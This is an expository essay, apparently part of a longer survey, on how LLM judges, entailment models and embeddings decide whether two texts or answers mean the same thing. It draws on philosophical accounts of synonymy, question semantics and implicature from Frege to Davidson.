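*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested whether a judge that prefers summary A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Four judges violated this pattern in only 0.8% to 4.1% of cases on average, and most violations were concentrated in a few documents. But preferring one summary to another is different from judging that two mean the same thing. A tie, or a verdict of "no difference", is closer to a verdict of "same meaning", and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 90% of violations involved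 ties. A can tie with B, and B with C, even when A is clearly better than C.

Even rare errors break many chains. If a judge wrongly separates a share $s$ of equivalent pairs, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts exactly two of the three pairs among three equivalent texts is

$$3s(1-s)^2$$

If a judge wrongly splits 5% of pairs that mean the same thing, about 13.5% of such chains are inconsistent. A direct test would give judges many sets of three texts and compare the three pairwise verdicts within each set.

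### How far people agree

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had about 50 people rate whether one sentence follows from another, for roughly 500 pairs. People often disagreed, and more ratings or more context didn't resolve this. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset by Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal, contains 100 judgements for each of more than 4,600 examples. Models of the time were nearly perfect on examples where people agreed but barely better than guessing where people were divided.

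Agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they compare. Balamurali and Cheng's annotators usually agreed on more than 95% of replies, because they only had to match a reply to a reference. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked people whether two explanations, one in English and one in Chinese, used the same reasoning. On the first 60 pairs, annotators agreed only 63% of the time. GPT-5.6, given the same instructions, agreed with them 58% of the time. Its errors were mostly small, but it never used the label "substantially different", so it tended towards false merges.

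The experts in *IDEAlign* may also have disagreed, but we can't tell how much from its results for mathematics. Giving every comment in a set equal probability produces a Hellinger distance of 0.650 when all the expert choices for that set fall on one comment. The reported average is 0.650 with no variation, so either the experts were unanimous on every set or, more likely, only one expert judged each set.

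When people disagree, accuracy depends on who happened to provide the labels. Suppose 60% of people would call two texts the same. A panel of three then has a majority for "same" with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

On such disputed pairs, a method that gives the more popular answer would still be marked wrong about 35% of the time, and two panels would agree only 54% of the time. An accuracy of 65% would therefore be the best possible result on these pairs, but a poor one on pairs with near-unanimous labels. Evaluators can report accuracy separately for clear and disputed pairs. They can also compare a method's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label, if enough people judged each pair.

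Some disagreement disappears once the instructions say which differences matter, such as how much detail an answer needs.

| Method | What it measures | Typical false merge | Typical false split | Cost | Can it use the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with cosine similarity | Closeness in topic, wording and style | A sentence and its negation | A full sentence and a bare name that give the same answer | One small-model run per text | Only if the encoder processes it with each answer |
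| Entailment model, both directions | Whether each text follows from the other | Two different claims that could both be true | An answer and a more detailed version of it | Two small-model runs per pair | Yes, if added to each answer |
| Entailment model, one direction | Whether a reply supports the reference | A correct reply with a false detail added | A reply that omits an unneeded detail of the reference | One small-model run per reply | Yes, if added to the reply and the reference |
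| LLM judge | The relation in the prompt, as the model interprets it | Long texts that differ in one important sentence | A less obvious rewording, especially with a small judge | One or two large-model runs per pair | Yes, in the prompt |

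## Philosophical accounts of sameness of meaning

Annotators agree more often when told which differences matter. Without such instructions, they must rely on a general notion of sameness of meaning. Philosophers have tried to define that notion since the 1890s, and some have concluded that it has no definite content.

### Reference and truth conditions

On the simplest definition, two expressions mean the same if they refer to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but the logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that they differ in meaning. Quine (1951) explains in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that astronomers needed observations to discover that the two were the same body. If the phrases had meant the same, thinking about their meanings would have been enough.

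Many graders mainly need to check whether two answers refer to the same thing, as "Poland" and "the early Polish state" do. But shared reference isn't always enough. "The author of *The Origin of Species*" refers to Charles Darwin, yet it is useless as an answer to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?"

The definition does worse with whole sentences. The logician Alonzo Church argued in 1943 that if a sentence refers to anything, it refers to its truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* sets out the argument in three lines, where $S$ is any true sentence and $\varnothing$ is the class with no members:

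$$S \qquad\qquad \{x : x = x \text{ and not-}S\} = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \varnothing = \varnothing$$

The first two lines are logically equivalent, because the class in the second line is empty exactly when $S$ is true. Replacing one name for the empty class with another turns the second line into the third. If neither step changes what a sentence refers to, every true sentence refers to the same thing as "$\varnothing = \varnothing$". "Paris is the capital of France" and "Water contains hydrogen" would then mean the same thing.

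A stricter definition requires two sentences to have the same truth value in every possible situation, not just the actual one. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, describe the standard way to make this precise. The content of a sentence is a function that gives its truth value in each possible world, a complete way things could be. If $V(A,w)$ is the truth value of sentence $A$ in world $w$, then $A$ and $B$ have the same truth conditions if and only if

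$$V(A,w) = V(B,w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

Comparing truth conditions distinguishes sentences that only happen to agree in truth value. In Quine's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals. But there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys, so "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney" have different truth conditions.

Defining sameness of meaning as sameness of truth conditions fails for mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" has the same truth conditions as Fermat's Last Theorem. By this definition the two mean the same thing, so anyone who believed the first would also believe the second, and a student asked to state the theorem could correctly write "1 + 1 = 2".

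### What a person could accept and doubt

The lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense* state Frege's own test in general terms. Two sentences differ in cognitive significance if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude, such as belief, towards one but not the other. The test separates "1 + 1 = 2" from Fermat's Last Theorem, because someone can easily accept the first and doubt the second. It also separates "The morning star is a planet" from "The evening star is a planet".

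On one test, two sentences mean the same thing if no rational person could accept one and doubt the other. The result depends on how rational the person has to be. A concert hall could be described as having 17 × 24 seats, 17 × 25 − 17 seats, 425 − 17 seats, or 408 seats. Even if each step is so easy that no rational person could accept one description and doubt the next, someone who hasn't done the whole calculation could still accept the first and doubt the last. Sameness of meaning would then not be transitive. Requiring the person to see every logical consequence at once would restore transitivity, but such a person could never accept 1 + 1 = 2 and doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, so those two statements would count as meaning the same thing.

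In 1947, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a definition of sameness of meaning that depends on sentence structure. According to Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, Carnap's criterion is that two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic. This means that they have the same structure and each part of one has the same intension as the matching part of the other. The intension of an expression is, roughly, what it refers to in each possible situation. For example, "5 + 2 > 3" is intensionally isomorphic to "V + II > III" but not to "7 > 3", which has a single number in place of the sum.

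Intensional isomorphism is too strict for most uses. It treats "Darwin wrote the book" and "The book was written by Darwin" as different in meaning, and does the same with "brother" and "male sibling". It can also be too loose, because it compares the smallest parts only by their intensions. For example, a positive whole number $n$ could be called "small" if it is below 3, and "soluble" if $x^n + y^n = z^n$ holds for some positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. By Fermat's Last Theorem, the two words necessarily apply to the same numbers, so "5 is small" and "5 is soluble" are isomorphic. Yet someone could reject the first and still wonder whether the second is true.

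| Pair | Same truth conditions | Same by Frege's test | Intensionally isomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem | yes | no | no |
| "Darwin wrote the book" and "The book was written by Darwin" | yes | yes | no |
| "5 is small" and "5 is soluble" | yes | no | yes |
| "Lawyers are wealthy" and "Attorneys are wealthy" | yes | disputed | yes |

### Mates's argument about synonyms

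The dispute over the last pair goes back to an argument that Benson Mates published in 1950. It aims to show that even close synonyms can't always replace each other in reports of what people believe or doubt. With the words "lawyer" and "attorney", it runs as follows:

1. "Lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms.
2. Replacing a word with a synonym never turns a true sentence into a false one.
3. It is true that nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
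4. It is false that nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy, because some philosophers do doubt this.
5. The sentence in step 4 differs from the one in step 3 only in having "attorneys" for the last "lawyers". Steps 1 and 2 therefore can't both be right.

The argument requires only that some philosophers have this doubt, even if they are wrong. Someone could raise the same doubt about any pair of words, so anyone who keeps the second premise must conclude that no two words are synonyms.

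Church replied in 1954 with an argument about translation, using "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" as his example. German has no separate word for a fortnight, which Church didn't consider a defect, since German also has no word for a period of 54 days and six hours. Mates's two sentences therefore have the same German translation. One German sentence can't be both true and false, so Church concluded that the two English sentences can't differ in truth value. He argued that people who think they doubt the second actually doubt something about words, such as whether everyone who fits the description "x is an attorney" also fits "x is a lawyer".

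The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1978 that these two doubts can't be separated. Someone fits the description "x is an attorney" if and only if they are an attorney, which is a truism, so a doubt about the words would lead back to a doubt about lawyers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Church answers that the truism is available only to people who know what "attorney" means in English. But the philosophers in Mates's argument do know this, and the article concedes that Church never explained how such a person could have the doubt about words.

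Church's reply also assumes that the translation preserves the truth value of both sentences. Translating them requires replacing two different English expressions with one German one inside a report of belief. The dispute is over whether this is always allowed, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts Mates's fourth step.

The problem can affect a rewording test. Changing "lawyers" to "attorneys" in "Are lawyers wealthy?" doesn't change the answer. But if a story says that Jones thinks "attorney" means a law student, the answer to "Does Jones think that lawyers are wealthy?" may differ from the answer to "Does Jones think that attorneys are wealthy?"

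### Doubts about whether there is anything to define

Nelson Goodman reached a conclusion similar to Mates's by a different route in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). He wanted to define sameness of meaning using only the things that words apply to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so comparing what the two words apply to can't distinguish them. His solution, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), was to also compare the longer phrases in which the words occur. "Unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" apply to different pictures, so the two words differ in meaning. On this definition, two terms have the same meaning if they apply to the same things and so do all the matching phrases that contain them.

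No two different terms pass this test. The phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a description of a bachelor but not of an unmarried man, and a similar phrase can be written for any other pair. Goodman accepted this result and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree. Two terms are more alike if only uninteresting phrases tell them apart. The degree of likeness therefore depends on which phrases someone finds interesting, and so does any threshold for counting two terms as the same in meaning.

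Quine argues that every definition of synonymy is circular. He starts with analytic statements, which are supposed to be true because of their meaning alone, such as "No bachelor is married." Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns this into a truth of logic, "No unmarried man is married." Explaining analytic truth this way requires an account of synonymy.

A dictionary can't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because its compilers record synonyms that people already use. Another proposed test is that two expressions are synonyms if exchanging them never changes the truth of a sentence. This test is too weak for a language that can only state what is the case, because it would make "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" synonyms if the two apply to the same animals. The test is strong enough for a language that also contains "necessarily", since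 "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true but becomes false when "kidney" replaces the second "heart". But Quine argues that the required sense of "necessarily" makes a statement true only when what follows is analytic, and analytic truth is what synonymy was supposed to explain.

Quine also considers defining two statements as synonymous if the same experiences would confirm or refute them. He objects that experience never tests a statement alone. A surprising measurement can count against a theory or the instrument, depending on which beliefs people are prepared to give up.

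Quine writes that, for most purposes, agreement about which things two terms apply to is as close to synonymy as anyone needs. He denies that there is a further fact about sameness of meaning that would settle the remaining cases, but he doesn't conclude that people should stop comparing texts.

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, reply that Quine asks too much of a definition. He wants strict conditions that use no word from the same family as the one being defined, and by that standard "true" and "morally wrong" would also make no sense. They also point out that people largely agree on how to apply the disputed words to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the words marked no distinction. They add that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, two sentences are synonymous when every true answer for one is also true for the other. They use this definition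 only to show that someone who gives up synonymy also has to give up the idea that sentences have meanings, and they don't claim that it explains anything.

They then show how to explain a member of the family without formally defining it. Suppose a neighbour says that a three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. Most people wouldn't believe it, but they would know what could change their minds. If the neighbour says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is literally true, listeners won't know what would count as evidence and will conclude that the neighbour is using a word in an unusual way. People are familiar with the difference between not believing a claim and not understanding it, even if the boundary is unclear.

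Grice and Strawson answer Quine's point about experience by amending the definition. On their version, two statements are synonymous if, given the same assumptions about everything else, the same experiences support or undermine both to the same degree. Grice and Strawson also distinguish giving up a statement because we change our minds about the facts from giving it up because its words change meaning. "The solar system has nine planets" is an example of the second. It was true by most astronomers' standards until 2006, when astronomers changed the definition of "planet", so the same words now make a different claim, which is false.

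Annotators agree closely when they match replies to a reference answer but much less when they compare reasoning, so the argument from agreement is convincing for the first kind of comparison and weak for the second. Agreement also doesn't show what people are agreeing about. Grice and Strawson concede that people could apply a pair of terms consistently while holding a mistaken theory of how the terms differ.

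Quine later made a more radical claim, the indeterminacy of translation. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, explains it with a man who says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," and adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that its juice tastes pleasant and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it makes more sense to translate his "hippopotamus" as "orange" than to assume he has astonishing beliefs about hippopotamuses. Before that point, a listener can say that he means what others mean and has odd beliefs, or that he means something else and has ordinary beliefs. According to Quine, no further fact decides which is right.

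If Quine is right, Church's reply to Mates is doubtful, because it relies on separating doubts about words from doubts about the world. Questioning copies of a debater has the same limit, since their answers reflect both what they mean by a word and what they believe about the thing it refers to. Indeterminacy doesn't make every translation acceptable, though. Davidson concludes that there can be several correct reports of what someone said, and that these need not be synonymous.

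### Saying the same thing

Davidson's own account starts from such reports. "Galileo said that the earth moves" is true although Galileo spoke Italian. Davidson analyses it as two utterances:

- Galileo said that.
- The earth moves.

The word "that" points to the second utterance, and the report is true if something Galileo said matches that utterance in content. Davidson calls the two speakers samesayers. In *What Galileo Said*, Biro (2021) stresses that this relation holds between utterances, and the sentences don't have to be synonymous. If Anna says "I'm hungry" and Ben says "Anna is hungry", they say the same thing, although their sentences differ in meaning. If Ben instead repeats Anna's sentence, he says something different from what she said.

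Davidson's account of samesaying suits a comparison of AI outputs better than a definition for isolated sentences does, because every output occurs in a conversation. But he deliberately leaves samesaying undefined. He wants to explain the grammar of reported speech, and he takes for granted that speakers can tell when two utterances match.

How closely a report must match the original utterance seems to depend on why someone wants the report. If a witness says that a man left at 14:58, a friend can fairly report that the witness said he left at about three. In court, the same report might be inaccurate. The later article *Davidson* allows for this variation by treating samesaying as a relation between speech acts and accepting that one utterance can say several things. This makes the judgement more realistic, but someone must still choose which of those things to compare.

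### The same answer to a question

Theories of questions offer a way to state the purpose exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* traces them to Charles Hamblin, who proposed in 1973 that the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. He didn't give a clear criterion for what counts as a possible answer. A person asked who is coming to dinner might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming" or "Some girls from my class are coming". On Hamblin's theory only the first is a possible answer, but according to the article, there is no clear reason to exclude the others.

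In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof defined a question by its complete answers instead. Two possibilities belong together if the complete true answer is the same in both. For a yes-or-no question such as "Does Mary walk?", the possibilities $i$ and $j$ belong together if and only if

$$V(\text{Mary walks},\, i) = V(\text{Mary walks},\, j)$$

Two possibilities are equivalent relative to a question if the question has the same answer in both. This equivalence relation sorts all possibilities into cells that don't overlap. A yes-or-no question has two cells, one for each answer. If there are three possible guests, "Who is coming to dinner?" has eight cells, one for each combination of guests, including no guests.

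These cells can be used to define "the same answer". Let $|A|$ be the set of possibilities in which reply $A$ is true, leaving out any that the people in the conversation have already ruled out. $A$ selects a cell if $|A|$ is not empty and lies entirely inside that cell. Two replies give the same answer to the question $Q$ if they select the same cell:

$$A \sim_Q B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad |A| \subseteq c \text{ and } |B| \subseteq c \text{ for some cell } c \text{ of } Q$$

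The cells don't overlap, so a reply can select at most one. Giving the same answer is therefore an equivalence relation among replies that select a cell.

In the BSkyB example, "It launched in 1998" and "It launched on 1 October 1998" differ in meaning, because a launch on 3 May 1998 would make the first true and the second false. Whether they give the same answer depends on the question.

| Reply | Cell for "In which year did it launch?" | Cell for "On which day did it launch?" |
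|---|---|---|
| "In 1998" | 1998 | none |
| "On 1 October 1998" | 1998 | 1 October 1998 |
| "On 3 May 1998" | 1998 | 3 May 1998 |
| "In 1998 or 1999" | none | none |

For the first question, the first three replies give the same answer. For the second, "In 1998" fits 365 cells, so it doesn't select a single one, and the other two dates give different answers. A reply can also give the right year and still be false, as "On 3 May 1998" does.

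Two replies can contradict each other and still give the same answer to a question. Suppose everyone knows that a meeting needs ten members for a quorum, and someone asks whether the meeting had one. "Exactly twelve members came" and "Exactly fifteen members came" both amount to "yes". "The meeting didn't take place" amounts to neither "yes" nor "no", because the question presupposes that the meeting took place. A grader needs a separate rule for such replies.

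The same words can also give different answers to different questions. Groenendijk and Stokhof compare "Who of John, Bill and Mary will go to the party?" with "Who of John, Bill and Mary will not go to the party?" The two questions have the same cells, since anything that fully settles one settles the other. But "John and Mary" means that only John and Mary will go when it answers the first question, and that only Bill will go when it answers the second. A consistent model should therefore answer "John and Mary" to one and "Bill" to the other. Comparing these short answers without their questions would make the model look inconsistent.

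Groenendijk and Stokhof also define a one-way relation between questions. One question entails another if every proposition that gives a true answer to the first also gives a true answer to the second. "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", but not the reverse. Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar relation to find training items that give away a test question.

### Where cells don't fit

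The theory assumes that a question asks for a complete answer, but someone who asks where to buy a newspaper usually needs only one place. "At the station" and "At the kiosk" both answer the question, and both can be true, so the cells of possibilities they cover overlap. Giving the same answer is then no longer transitive. "At the station and at the kiosk" lies inside both cells, so it matches each of the shorter replies, though they don't match each other. Questions with several correct answers, such as those in POTATO, raise the same difficulty.

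More recent theories, called inquisitive semantics, allow cells to overlap. Under these theories, any reply that resolves the issue is an answer, and so is every more informative reply. This describes the newspaper question correctly, but a program that sorts such replies into separate groups needs another rule, for example that a reply naming two places forms its own group.

People's interests also may not divide the possibilities into non-overlapping groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that someone might want to distinguish situation $w$ from $v$ without wanting to distinguish either from a third, $u$. A cook may care about the difference between an oven at 180 degrees and one at 190, but not between 180 and 185 or between 185 and 190. Some theorists responded by giving up transitivity, but their version then failed for questions with three or more alternatives.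 NoveltyBench's functional equivalence can also fail to be transitive.

The wording of a question often doesn't determine how finely to divide the possible answers. "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" could ask for a year or a day. Philosophers disagree even when the wording is clear. Most deny that "Someone over three inches tall" answers the question of who was President of the United States in 1978, but at least one theorist counts it as a correct answer. An evaluator who wants consistent verdicts therefore has to state the required level of detail.

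### What a speaker says and what a speaker implies

Two texts can say the same thing and still leave a reader with different beliefs. Paul Grice, who co-wrote the reply to Quine, distinguished between what is communicated through meaning and what is communicated in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." The sentence is true of anyone who has never been convicted, but the speaker suggests that a conviction wouldn't be surprising. Grice called such a suggestion a conversational implicature.

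The best-known case is "some". "Some of the patients recovered" is true even if all of them did. A listener will usually conclude that not all recovered, because a speaker who knew they all had would normally say so. The speaker can cancel this suggestion without contradiction by adding "in fact, all of them did". This is evidence that "not all" is implied and isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning.

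In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale lists three things that Grice distinguished: what a sentence means, what a speaker says by uttering it on a particular occasion, and what the speaker means by uttering it. Two outputs can match on one of these and differ on another.

| Pair | What is said | What a listener would usually conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Some patients recovered" and "Some but not all patients recovered" | different | the same |
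| "Some patients recovered" and "It is not the case that no patients recovered" | nearly the same | possibly different |

Whether to compare only what two outputs say or also what they imply depends on the use. Comparing what they say is enough to check a summary for false statements. Checking whether it misleads readers also requires looking at what it implies, because "some patients recovered" is true of a trial in which every patient recovered but suggests that some didn't. Framing raises a similar issue, since equivalent statements can leave readers with different impressions.

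Implicature also affects which cell a reply selects. If the question is "Did all the patients recover?", the literal meaning of "Some did" is compatible with both yes and no, so it selects neither cell. Most people would still take the reply as a "no". A grader whose reference answer is "no" has to decide whether to accept an answer that the model only implied.

### What the three methods assume

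Mutual entailment comes closest to sameness of truth conditions. If $A$ and $B$ entail each other, they are true in exactly the same situations. An ideal entailment model run in both directions would therefore treat all mathematical truths as equivalent and ignore implicature.

Actual entailment models differ from this ideal in both respects. The people who label their training pairs mostly judge what a reader would conclude, not what holds in every possible situation. If some labelers read "some" as "not all", the model may learn to treat "all" and "some" as contradictory. An ordinary classifier also can't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so it is unlikely to classify "1 + 1 = 2" as entailing it. It is closer to Frege's test because it tends to accept only steps that a reader would find obvious. Like that test, it can fail to be transitive when many easy steps add up to a hard one.

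Even a perfect entailment model would measure the wrong relation for many questions. An answer with a full date gives more information than one with only the year, even when the question is placed before each answer. To test for the same answer, the model would have to decide whether both replies settle the question in the same way and ignore any other differences.

Embeddings are based on the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, which the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. Quine discusses a similar test, whether exchanging two expressions keeps a sentence true, but training on ordinary text mainly shows whether the exchange keeps the sentence likely. "Hot" and "cold" fit equally well in "The water is too ___ to drink", but swapping them can make a true sentence false. This helps explain why embeddings often place a sentence close to its opposite.

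Goodman's degrees of likeness differ from cosine similarity, though the two may look similar. He compared terms by the things that phrases containing them apply to, while a language model learns from which words occur together. His account also doesn't supply a threshold for sameness of meaning.

Further training can change what an embedding measures. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that comes close to measuring whether two replies give the same answer. It does so only for questions with exactly one complete answer, where all correct answers select the same cell.

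LLM judges imitate human practice rather than applying a definition of sameness of meaning. They learn from text in which people paraphrase, translate, correct and contradict each other, and often from people's ratings as well. Grice and Strawson's argument from agreement is the best philosophical case for relying on the judges' verdicts, because it treats consistent use of a distinction in new cases as evidence that the distinction is real. If the prompt states the question, context and purpose, a judge can also take them into account, which makes LLM judging the easiest of the three methods to adapt to a question's cells.

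A judge that imitates people also imitates their disagreements, and the wording of the prompt influences whose practice it follows. It may agree with people on ordinary pairs for the wrong reasons and disagree with them on unusual ones. Charitable interpretation can cause errors too. Davidson recommends interpreting people so that most of what they say makes sense, which is why an interpreter would take a speaker's "hippopotamus" to mean "orange". A judge that reads a reply this way with the reference answer in view could treat a wrong protein variant, such as KRAS G12D for KRAS G12C, as a typo and accept it.
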